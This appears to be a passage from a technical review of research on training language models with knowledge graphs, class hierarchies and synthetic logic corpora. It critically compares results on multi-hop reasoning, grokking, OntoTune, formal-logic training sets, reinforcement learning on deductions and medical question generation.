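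Estimates of how much a model can memorise are far higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models trained on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8, so the figure depends heavily on the models and the training.

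The figures of 2 and 0.008 bits per parameter count different bits, as Wang, Tan and colleagues point out, so dividing one by the other does not show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as memorising. The example graph has two million triples. If its links lead to random entities, recording each tail takes about 17 bits, or 34 million bits in all. At 2 bits per parameter, a model could memorise the graph with about 17 million parameters. The scaling law gives 125 million, about seven times as many. With the other two estimates of memory capacity, the ratio would be about three or thirteen.

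The law is also untested on ordinary text. The paper suggests that developers could extract a graph from a training corpus and use the graph's entropy to predict the model size they need, but nobody has yet checked such a prediction.

### Each extra hop needs more training questions

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a model needs to chain two, three or four facts. They invented 500 people in five layers of 100 and linked each person to 20 people in the layer above, through relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". They trained a network with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on a profile of every person and on questions with answers, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then tested it on new questions about the same people. Guessing a random person in the right layer would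 score 1%.

| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | | | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | | | 100% |

Small models can learn to chain four facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but each additional hop took about ten times as many training questions. On a smaller graph of 250 people and ten relations, each hop took four or five times as many, and models with up to 770 million parameters needed just as many questions as smaller ones. The number still grew with each hop when training started from a GPT-2 that had already learned from ordinary text.

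The cause seems to be the number of possible sequences of relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the smallest training set. This fits Wold and colleagues' finding that their models learned each sequence of relations as a separate pattern. But Yao and colleagues' models did generalise to some extent. The four-hop model trained on two million of the 16 million possible questions, or an eighth, whereas the two-hop model trained on half.

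Longer chains also need more layers. The researchers changed the network's internal values one layer at a time and found that early layers identify the first bridge entity and later layers identify the next ones in order. On the smaller graph, the score on two-hop questions rose from 31% with two layers to 96% with three, and the score on four-hop questions rose from 38% with three layers to 95% with five.

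Training with a curriculum, which presents easy questions before hard ones, reduced the amount of data needed. The model trained on two-hop questions first, with three-hop and then four-hop questions added later. It learned the four-hop task from 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 easier ones, instead of two million four-hop questions. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start didn't reduce the number of four-hop questions needed, so the order mattered. Even with the curriculum, the requirement grew with the number of hops, though more slowly, from 40,000 three-hop questions to 100,000 four-hop ones.

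### Why composition fails where comparison succeeds

In this experiment, the facts behind the test questions had appeared in training questions, but in other combinations. A harder test uses facts that the model has seen only on their own. It is also more realistic, because most facts in a large corpus never appear in a multi-hop question.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, ran this test on a random graph of 2,000 entities with 20 links each. They showed an eight-layer network all 40,000 basic facts and set aside 5% of these, which they never combined with others. From the remaining 95% they made two-hop facts, and they trained on some of these and kept others for testing. The ratio of inferred to basic facts is

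$$\phi = \frac{\text{two-hop facts in the training set}}{\text{basic facts that can be combined}}.$$

When the training set held 7.2 two-hop combinations for every individual fact, the network had memorised it after about 14,000 steps but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the same facts. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and the score rose to nearly 100%. Such a late jump from memorising to generalising is known as grokking. It came earlier when the ratio of combinations to facts was higher, and at a ratio of 18 the network reached 96.7% before it had finished memorising. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed increased the total amount of data but had little effect on the timing.

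The researchers explain grokking by how much the network has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything has to store 8,200 items for every 1,000 basic facts. A network that chains facts needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or 2,000 items. Weight decay, which steadily pushes parameters towards smaller values during training, favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

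On two-hop questions about the 5% of facts that had never been combined, however, the network still scored zero after two million training steps. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass the bridge entity to the upper layers, which look up the second. The network fails because the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact, and they acquire one only if the fact was used as a second hop in training. Suppose "Emil lives in Porto" appeared in training only on its own. When the network is asked where Clara's friend lives, the lower layers find Emil, but the upper layers have no record of where he lives.

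Comparison questions, such as whether Anton is older than Felix, also need two facts, but the network succeeded on them even with facts it had never used in a comparison. Neither age depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at once and the upper layers only have to compare them. The network therefore needs to store only one copy of each fact.

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the two steps of a two-hop question separately. The model could eventually use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first step of a new question, but never as the second. When the researchers removed certain facts from the second step of all training questions, the model failed on new questions that needed them there and did as well as before on the rest. They also trained a model on two-hop questions without any single triples. It still learned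 to answer new ones, and adding the triples only made it learn sooner.

### Two ways to make unseen facts combine

If upper layers lack a copy of the facts, one solution is to use the same layers twice. Wang, Yue and colleagues made the first four layers share their parameters with the last four, and the network slowly began to combine facts it had never seen combined. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied such looped networks in more detail in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* and found that an ordinary eight-layer network never scored above zero on these questions, while four layers run twice learned to answer them. Running the four layers four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000.

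Looped networks can also follow chains longer than any in their training. One that ran its layers eight times learned questions of up to 16 hops through a curriculum, then answered 24-hop questions when allowed more loops. Too many loops made its answers worse. Kohli and colleagues prepared 15,000 questions for each chain length, so the tenfold growth per hop is not inherent in multi-hop questions. However, their graph was smaller, with 200 entities and ten relations, and they built it differently.

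The other solution changes only the training data. In a two-hop question, the second relation comes later in the text than it does in a single triple. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) therefore trained an ordinary network on a second version of every basic fact, with a meaningless placeholder that moves the fact to the position of a second step. The network learned to answer all the two-hop questions about facts it had never seen combined. Without the second versions, its accuracy stayed near zero.

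This worked only when the training data included two-hop questions and the facts in those questions also had second versions. The researchers suggest that the shared format links the facts missing from those questions to the ones the network can already chain. The method relies on every question having the same rigid layout, whereas ordinary sentences have no fixed position for a second step. Still, it shows that an ordinary network can combine facts that were never combined in training, and that whether it does can depend on how those facts appear in training.

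### Real facts and incorrect ones

Real collections of facts rarely offer so many combinations. Clara's family has six triples and five two-hop paths, so the ratio of paths to triples is only 0.83 even if every path is in the training set. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) report that grokking requires a ratio of at least about 3.6 and is slow at that level. They show that in a large random graph with $b$ links per entity, the ratio of $n$-hop facts to basic facts can't exceed about $b^{\,n-1}$. FB15K-237 has about 21 links per entity, so its average ratio could reach the threshold, but each relation has to reach it separately, and rare relations often won't.

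Abramov and colleagues raised the ratio of inferred to basic facts by using language models to generate more facts and questions. They started from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia with a ratio of about 0.5. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they expanded 120 basic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000. For composition questions, such as who directed the sequel of a film, they expanded 200 basic and 100 inferred facts to 800 and 5,000. They trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch on short triples.

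| New questions about facts never combined in training | Original data | With added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 96% |
| Composition | 3% | 7% |

As on the invented graphs, the network succeeded at comparison but failed at composition, despite scoring 93% on new combinations of familiar facts. The paper's headline figure of 95–100% accuracy therefore applies only to comparison. Comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so the original 59% was not much better than guessing. The gains were also smaller when the network learned from full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of triples.

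The paper also reports that factually incorrect additions can help by making the model rely on relations instead of memorising. This is plausible, since a false fact can form a link in a chain of reasoning as easily as a true one, and the invented graphs contain no true facts. But the experiments compare the original data with a much larger set in which some additions may be wrong. They don't compare correct additions with the same number of incorrect ones, so the gain may come entirely from the higher ratio. The researchers warn that false additions could overwrite real knowledge, which would be unacceptable in medicine or law.

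### What adding triples to ordinary text would do

These experiments suggest that adding a graph's triples to a training corpus mostly increases the number of individual facts a model can recall. Karmim and colleagues tried this on a small scale, adding triples to their invented biographies. The triples repeated facts already in the biographies, so the test isolates the effect of the structured format. Accuracy on two-hop questions was 1%.

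Adding combined facts worked better, but only if they left out the bridge entity, as in "Clara's friend lives in Porto". Statements that named it, as in "Clara's friend Emil lives in Porto", left accuracy at 2% when used alone. The best mixture of formats reached 76% accuracy but helped only with people who had appeared in combined facts. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine formats tested. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at that level, even for people who had appeared in two-hop facts. In one condition, accuracy on single facts about people left out of the combined facts fell from 97% to 40%, probably because combined facts took up 70% of the training data.

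This is compatible with the work of Wang, Tan and colleagues, whose models inferred missing links after training on nothing but triples, because their training sets included triples that could be deduced from others. A triple such as (Anton, grandfather of, Clara) is a two-hop fact that leaves out the person who links them, so these models did see combined facts. A developer who wants a model to combine facts implicitly should therefore add many of the triples that follow from the graph's rules, or two-hop statements made from its paths. At a ratio of 3.6 two-hop statements per triple, FB15K-237 would need about 1.1 million of them. Longer chains would need many more, unless a curriculum or a looped network reduces the number.

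Much of this may not apply to models that write out their steps. The whole network runs again for each written step, so the model no longer needs a second copy of each fact in its upper layers, or more layers for longer chains. Plain triples that would be of little use for implicit reasoning might therefore help a model that can already split a question into steps. Training on written explanations can teach that skill.

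Writing out reasoning steps helps with some problems more than others. Wang, Yue and colleagues also tested models on comparing two people's ages when neither age is given. The model has to infer the answer from comparisons with other people, and finding the right comparisons among thousands of facts is a search problem related to finding a path through a graph. A small network trained on those facts until it grokked scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Both did worse when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly from the same facts. These two models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's systems.

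Large models also differ from these small ones because they are trained on ordinary text, which sometimes states related facts close together or combines them in one sentence. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this could replace the deliberate training their models needed.

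## Training on class hierarchies and logical rules

An ontology states its rules outright, as axioms, whereas the small networks in the last section had to learn a graph's rules from examples. Software can use these axioms to infer new statements and check data for errors (*Ontology Learning with LLMs*, 2025). The simplest axioms place one class under another, as in "every cat is a carnivore". Classes inherit properties from the classes above them, so a property stated once for carnivores also holds for cats, tigers and all other carnivores.

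Other axioms are constraints, which rule out certain combinations of facts. Suppose a graph lists Fae as an animal. Under the open-world assumption, Fae might also be a plant, unless the ontology includes the constraint that no animal is a plant. With such constraints, a program can safely write questions whose correct answer is "no".

### From axioms to a training example

Three axioms are enough for a short deduction:

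$$\text{cat}(\text{Fae}), \qquad \forall x\,(\text{cat}(x) \to \text{carnivore}(x)), \qquad \forall x\,(\text{carnivore}(x) \to \neg\,\text{herbivore}(x))$$

Here $\forall x$ means "for every $x$", the arrow means "if … then", and $\neg$ means "not". The first two axioms imply that Fae is a carnivore, and the third then implies that she is not a herbivore. Both steps use modus ponens, the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q". Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, use sentence templates to turn deductions like this into text. The result might look like this:

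| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Facts | Every carnivore is a mammal. Fae is a cat. No carnivore is a herbivore. Every cat is a carnivore. |
| Question | Is Fae a herbivore? |
| Steps | Fae is a cat, so she is a carnivore. No carnivore is a herbivore, so Fae is not a herbivore. |
| Answer | No |

The fact about mammals is a distractor, which is of no use for this question.

A model trained on examples from a class hierarchy has to memorise the hierarchy if the prompts leave out the facts. If the prompts contain all the facts and those facts are about invented things, deduction is the only skill the training can improve.

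### OntoTune: training on a medical hierarchy

SNOMED CT is an ontology of about 368,000 medical concepts, with 246,000 links from a concept to a broader one. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) points out that an ontology of this size is impractical to put in a prompt, which is one reason to train on it instead. The direct way is to turn each link into a question, so that the model practises listing the broader terms for a given concept. Liu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *OntoTune*, compared this with a less direct method, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their method has three steps:

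1. The model responds to three prompts about each concept, which ask for a summary card, a definition with related terms, and an account of current research. It responds to each prompt twice, once without help and once with the concept's definition, broader terms and synonyms in the prompt.
2. A program measures how similar the two responses are in meaning and wording. For each type of prompt, it keeps the 100,000 least similar pairs. The researchers assume that similar responses mean the model already knows the entry.
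3. The researchers fine-tune the model to give the second response without the ontology text.

If $x$ is the prompt, $o$ the ontology text, and $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}$ the model before and after training, the aim is

$$f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x, o).$$

The model also wrote much of the ontology text, because SNOMED CT has definitions for only 8,275 of its concepts. This can introduce errors. In one of the paper's sample responses, the model describes the queenfish as a snail, even though the prompt listed a family of fish as the queenfish's broader term.

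| Test | Llama 3 | Trained directly on links | OntoTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding broader terms, medical | 54.9 | 58.7 | 65.5 |
| Finding broader terms, general English | 51.6 | 48.4 | 53.0 |
| Medical questions, no practice | 56.9 | 49.9 | 58.7 |
| Medical questions, after practice | 60.2 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.5 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Safe responses to disguised harmful requests | 96.4 | 73.3 | 92.7 |

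In the first two rows, a score of 100 means the model always ranked a correct term first. All the models had already been trained on this task. The medical scores are averages over six sets of exam and research questions.

Direct training helped most with finding broader medical terms, which is almost the same as the training task. On medical questions, it raised the score by half a point after practice. Without practice it lowered the score by seven points, probably because the model had learned a single rigid format. OntoTune gained more and lost little general ability. However, a 2019 system without a large language model had already scored 64.5 on finding broader medical terms.

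It is unclear how much of OntoTune's gain comes from the hierarchy. The model wrote its own training text, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's explanations. When the stronger DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the text instead, the average on medical questions fell from 62.5 to 61.2. But the researchers didn't train a model on its own responses written without the ontology text, so practice at writing about medicine could account for some or all of the gain. They also didn't test a shuffled hierarchy.

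Liu and colleagues attribute the gain on medical questions to better-organized knowledge, since the ontology contains few of the facts that the questions cover. A second model, Qwen2, scored higher on ARC, a test of school science, and they suggest on this basis that training on structured data improved its planning. However, none of their tests measures planning.

### Training on what the rules imply

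OntoTune uses the ontology's existing links. In *Fine-tuning Large Enterprise Language Models via Ontological Reasoning*, Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2023) first use their reasoning program, Vadalog, to apply a company's rules to its database until they produce no new facts. They then train a language model on the results.

In their example, a trader orders 0.3 units of an asset at a price of $124 and later sells at $147. One rule accepts any order placed while the market is open. A second computes the value of the position, 0.3 × 124 = $37.20, and a third computes the profit, 0.3 × 147 − 37.20 = $6.90. The system turns each step into a sentence that gives the reason for the conclusion. An outside language model writes question templates with blanks for names and numbers, and a program fills in the blanks, so the company's data never reaches the model.

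The paper reports only a demonstration on six sample questions, without scores. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of T5 on the database facts and another on the derived facts. When asked why the order was accepted, the database-facts model answered "As it is a trade", while the derived-facts model correctly answered that the market was open. But the derived-facts model's training data included such explanations, so this shows recall rather than deduction. The database-facts model also gave $37.20 and $6.90 in its answers, which can be derived only by using the rules, so it is unclear how the two training sets differed.

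A proper test would leave some derived facts out of the training data and check whether the model can infer them, as Wang, Tan and colleagues did with invented graphs.

### RuleTaker and PrOntoQA

Other researchers put all the facts in the prompt and train the model only to draw conclusions from them. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated facts and if-then rules in English and trained models, called RuleTakers, to judge whether a statement follows from them. The models reached 99% accuracy, and more than 95% on chains of reasoning longer than those in training. These scores are weak evidence of general reasoning, because the examples used only about 100 words and two deduction rules. Later studies found that models trained on such data often learn superficial cues.

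Saparov and He built PrOntoQA to test models rather than train them. Each question comes with a hierarchy of three to ten classes, usually with invented names such as "wumpus", and takes one, three or five uses of modus ponens to answer. They tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. In five-step problems with invented names, 93% of the steps the model wrote were valid, but its accuracy fell to chance when the facts appeared in the reverse of the order needed for the proof.

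Most of the failed proofs first went wrong with a step that was valid but useless, such as concluding that Fae is a mammal when the question is whether she is a herbivore. Saparov and He describe this as a failure of proof planning. Choosing among valid steps is a search problem, so it resembles planning more than looking up a known chain of relations does. It is still easier than planning actions, because a useless deduction never rules out a useful one.

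With true facts about real animals, accuracy didn't fall when the number of steps rose from three to five, because the model could skip steps by using facts it had already learned. This is why corpora meant to teach deduction usually use invented or random facts.

### Formal-logic corpora

*Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLD, a corpus that replaces RuleTaker's two rules with 13 basic ones. Together, these can produce every valid deduction in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some". *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) extended FLD to about 50 rules by adding common shortcuts, such as turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P".

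A program builds a random deduction, fills it with random words and translates it into English. The model receives the facts and a hypothesis, and has to write the steps and then label the hypothesis as proved, disproved or undecided. The researchers trained copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each on 100,000 examples from one corpus.

| Training corpus | Rules | Steps | Logic | Mathematics | Code | MMLU-Pro |
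|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 2 | 1–5 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| RuleTaker | 2 | 1–5 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| FLD | 13 | 1–8 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Extended FLD | about 50 | 1–8 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 54.4 |

The logic column averages several tests, and gains on individual tests reached 30 points. On one that requires guessing a missing premise, which the models were not trained to do, the score rose from 84.0 to 95.7. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the extended corpus added 5.0 points when the model answered directly but only 1.5 when it wrote out its steps first.

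These gains come from practice at deduction, not from a hierarchy of concepts, because random facts can't help on the tests. PARARULE-Plus, a variant of RuleTaker, is a rough control for the format, since training on it followed the same procedure but barely changed the logic score. The gains on code are less convincing because PARARULE-Plus produced almost half of the largest one without improving logic. The number of rules and steps can't explain all the results, since RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus have the same number of each but only RuleTaker clearly helped.

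### Distractors, unknown facts and varied wording

Morishita and colleagues used arbitrary facts in the corpus because a model may learn a rule only for familiar things if the training examples always mention them. They included distractors that look almost sufficient to prove a conclusion because models in early experiments often concluded R from "P" and "if P and Q, then R", which don't establish whether R is true. They varied the wording to keep a model from responding only to certain phrases.

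The researchers tested these ideas by removing one feature at a time and training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on each reduced corpus.

| Training corpus | Logic | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Extended FLD | 52.2 | 52.0 |
| Without distractors | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| With only two rules | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| With only one-step deductions | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| With only 100 words | 52.2 | 51.4 |
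| With one wording per formula | 52.2 | 51.3 |

Only removing distractors or varied rules made much difference to logic scores, although the paper calls every feature indispensable. Even the most damaging removal left about three-quarters of the gain on logic. Removing the large vocabulary or the varied wording didn't affect logic scores, and it lowered the overall averages mostly through a group of science and commonsense tests. On those tests, models trained on any of the five reduced corpora scored about two points below the model trained on the full corpus. Such a uniform drop suggests a cause other than the missing features.

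The choice of optimizer mattered more. The researchers used one that keeps the parameters close to their original values, because learning many random facts could displace real ones. When they trained the smaller model on PARARULE-Plus, its overall average went from 47.9 to 48.1 with this optimizer, but fell to 43.5 with an ordinary one.

### Learning logic before language

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a small network, with about 250 million parameters, to produce the next step of purely symbolic deductions using 247 rules. They then discarded everything the network had learned about individual symbols, kept the rest, and trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. No facts could carry over to the new vocabulary, so any benefit has to come from the structure of the deductions or from the extra training.

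On 17 language tasks, including word forms and reading comprehension, the network averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for one that skipped the first stage. Starting with formal languages of matching brackets gave 80.3%, and starting with procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. However, the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one network with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, which favors those networks. The tasks also measure basic language skills more than reasoning. All three first stages improved prediction of ordinary text by only about 1%.

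### Reinforcement learning on deductions

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning instead of example proofs. Their program, ScaleLogic, generates four candidate conclusions about people with invented properties and builds a proof for each. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing or negating one axiom, so only one conclusion still follows. The model receives a reward only for choosing that conclusion in the required format.

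The researchers varied the depth of the proofs and the richness of the logic, starting with if-then rules and adding "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. The number of training steps $T$ needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with depth $D$ as

$$T \propto D^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ was 1.05 for if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training needed in the first case and multiplied it by six in the second.

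Training on the richest logic also transferred best, raising the average score on eight mathematics and science tests from 49.4 to 60.1, whereas training on if-then rules alone never raised it above 52.0. To find out why, the researchers compared several kinds of training on problems of the same depth in the richest logic, using about the same amount of training for each.

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Mathematics and science |
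|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| Reward for format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

Practice with the format therefore explains none of the transfer. Although the reward did not depend on the reasoning, about 95% of the statements the model wrote in a sample of correctly answered problems were true. Fine-tuning on correct proofs gave the best results on the deduction task but halved the score on other tests. The fine-tuned model wrote about seven statements per problem, compared with about 50 for the model trained with the reward, so it may have lost the tendency to reason at length.

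Morishita and colleagues also fine-tuned on written proofs, but their models improved at mathematics. Their protective optimizer may explain the difference. Training on proofs does not always harm small models. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that fine-tuning two models, each with under 2 billion parameters, on problems combining logic and arithmetic improved their scores on tests ranging from school mathematics to the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

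Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 on 3-SAT puzzles, which require choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds. This raised mathematics and science scores by 4.7 points, compared with 6.3 for ScaleLogic after about the same number of training steps. Much of the gain may therefore come from practising any difficult search with checkable answers, rather than deduction in particular.

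Results still depend on the choice of puzzles. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) compared a set of logic puzzles with versions that an automated pipeline had developed from them. Training on the new versions gave a score 4.9 points higher on the 2025 AIME than the same amount of training on the originals. Adding the visual pattern puzzles of ARC-AGI to a mixture of mathematics and logic coincided with a drop of four to five points on AIME problems.

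ScaleLogic's simplest problems are chains of if-then rules, like the one from cat to carnivore to mammal. A class hierarchy such as SNOMED CT supplies mostly links of this kind. At similar depths, training on if-then rules added only 0.5 points on mathematics and science, while training on the richest logic added 8.1. Training on chains of subclass links would therefore probably do little for general reasoning. Problems with richer logic look more promising, and a program can generate them without a real ontology.

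## Fine-tuning on questions and explanations built from graph paths

A medical knowledge graph records which drugs treat a disease and what the disease can cause, as well as class links, so its paths support more varied questions than a class hierarchy does. Researchers have recently turned such paths into exam-style questions, paired each with a written explanation, and fine-tuned existing models on these pairs. The models write out their steps before answering, so they avoid the limits on implicit reasoning seen in small networks.

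In most of these projects, a stronger teacher model writes the explanations. Only *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025) came close to isolating the graph's contribution, by having the same teachers explain the same questions without the graph. Those explanations usually worked better than the ones written with it.

### From a path to a training example

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, started from a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges many medical vocabularies. They built each training example in five steps:

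1. A program picks a starting entity, favouring those it has rarely used.
2. It chooses a length of one, two or three hops and follows random links from there, never returning to an entity.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, reads the path and writes a short patient case with a multiple-choice question. Answering it should require following the whole path. The program discards badly formatted questions and those with near-duplicate options.
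4. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the question and the path and writes a reasoning trace.
5. Two models check that the answer follows from the case and the path, and that the path supports every claim in the trace. The example stays only if both approve.

In the first step, if entity $i$ has appeared $f_i$ times so far, the program picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1/(f_i+1)}{\sum_j 1/(f_j+1)}.$$

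An unused entity is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen as one that has appeared nine times. Without this rule, the questions could cluster around a few well-connected diseases.

The table shows a three-hop question from the project, slightly shortened. Two conditions are "allelic" if variants of the same gene cause them.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Path | Juvenile colonic polyposis → may be allelic with → hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia → may cause → arteriovenous malformation → may cause → intracranial arteriovenous malformation |
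| Question | A 14-year-old boy has rectal bleeding, many polyps in the colon, and widened blood vessels on his lips and in his nose. Which abnormality of the brain's blood vessels should his doctor consider? |
| Options | Moyamoya disease; cerebral amyloid angiopathy; intracranial arteriovenous malformation; cavernous malformations |
| Answer | Intracranial arteriovenous malformation |

The question describes symptoms without naming the polyp disease or the condition that links it to the brain. A model has to recognise the disease from the symptoms and recall the linking condition.

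The checks don't guarantee that a question follows its path. In another of the paper's sample questions, the path runs from a lung disease through high blood pressure in the lungs to nitric oxide, a treatment. But the four options don't include nitric oxide, and the highlighted answer is sildenafil, another drug for the same condition.

Dedhia and colleagues created QwQ-Med-3 by fine-tuning QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 24,000 such examples, divided evenly among the three path lengths. They left out longer paths because these often ran through weak or meaningless links.

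### Which path lengths helped

To test their models, the researchers used the same pipeline to write ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions spread evenly over 15 categories of disease. About 82% of the questions have two or three hops and the rest have four or five. They then fine-tuned QwQ-32B on four training sets, using the same amount of computation for each:

- 8,000 one-hop examples
- 8,000 three-hop examples
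- 8,000 examples of one, two and three hops
- 24,000 examples of one, two and three hops

Each set gave a higher overall score than the one before it. Switching from one-hop to three-hop examples produced a large gain, and tripling the size of the mixed set produced a smaller one.

The best path length depended on question difficulty, measured by how often the original QwQ-32B answered correctly in 16 attempts. On easy questions, training on three-hop examples alone was slightly worse than training on one-hop examples, and the 8,000 mixed examples were slightly better. On medium questions, the mixed set was close to the best. On the hardest questions, the three-hop set beat the mixed set of the same size. The larger mixed set improved on the smaller one at every difficulty level.

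These results suggest that longer paths help with harder questions, but two other differences could explain them. A three-hop example contains three links and a one-hop example only one, so the model trained on three-hop examples was given up to three times as many facts. ICD-Bench also has no one-hop questions, so three-hop examples resemble the test more closely. A fairer comparison would split each three-hop path into three one-hop examples, so that both models were trained on the same facts.

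The paper also reports that QwQ-Med-3's lead over the original model, QwQ-32B, was widest on the hardest questions, where QwQ-32B scored close to zero. This is partly because the researchers defined the hardest questions as the ones QwQ-32B usually gets wrong, so a model that simply made different mistakes would also do better on them. The comparison between the four training sets doesn't have this problem, because the researchers didn't use any of the models trained on those sets to define difficulty.

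### A test from the same graph and tests from outside it

Dedhia and colleagues report that QwQ-Med-3 scored 84.7% on ICD-Bench. It beat other open models by 10 to 20%, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of the time. The comparison with those two was uneven because QwQ-Med-3 could take a majority vote over several answers, while the commercial models gave only one.

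QwQ-Med-3 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the explanations it was trained on. Gemini had the graph paths in its prompt when it wrote the explanations but not during the test, so imitation of Gemini can't easily explain QwQ-Med-3's lead. The lead more likely comes from knowledge of what the graph contains, along with practice at this style of question and from the majority vote.

The researchers removed training examples whose whole path appeared in ICD-Bench, as well as any whose wording was too similar to a test question. They allowed individual links to appear in both the training and test data, to test whether the model could combine familiar facts in new ways. ICD-Bench therefore doesn't show how well the model handles facts it never saw in training, or questions written by someone else.

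Among existing medical tests, MedQA contains questions from the US medical licensing exam, PubMedQA has questions about research abstracts, MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MMLU-Med is the medical part of a general knowledge test.

| Test | QwQ-32B, one answer | QwQ-Med-3, one answer | QwQ-32B, voting | QwQ-Med-3, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.62 | 82.72 | 87.09 | 85.39 |
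| PubMedQA | 71.00 | 76.00 | 78.02 | 78.19 |
| MedMCQA | 69.26 | 71.03 | 71.62 | 73.25 |
| MMLU-Med | 90.46 | 90.64 | 91.56 | 92.90 |
| Average | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 82.4 |

With one answer per question, training raised the average by one point, all of it from a five-point gain on PubMedQA. With voting, that gain almost disappeared. Voting alone raised the original model's PubMedQA score by seven points. The training may have made the model's answers more consistent without teaching it much that the test required.

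Dedhia and colleagues say the results differ because the outside tests mostly measure recall, whereas ICD-Bench measures reasoning. But MedQA also presents patient cases, and *KARMA* (Choi, Jeong and Park, 2026) lists it among the tests that require chaining several facts. If training on paths had made the model better at chaining medical facts in general, its MedQA score should not have fallen by three points. The original model had little room to improve on MedQA, which could hide a small benefit but doesn't explain a decline. Most of the gain on ICD-Bench therefore probably comes from learning the graph's facts and the pipeline's style of question.

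A model that knows one graph well can still be useful, for example to a hospital or company that relies on that graph. But knowing one graph well is a narrower achievement than the medical "superintelligence" named in the paper's title.

### Applying the method to extracted graphs

Medical experts built UMLS, and most fields have no comparable resource. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) therefore had a language model extract a graph from one neuroscience textbook. Two other models checked each triple and rejected 1,843 of the first 8,000. A separate network then proposed more triples, which went through the same check, and the final graph had 19,755 triples. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on one- and two-hop questions and tested it on questions with three to five hops.

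The model reportedly beat a leading general-purpose model on those questions. However, all the questions come from the same graph, so this result has the same limits as ICD-Bench. Training also had a second stage, which used reinforcement learning with rewards computed from the paths, a method from *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026).

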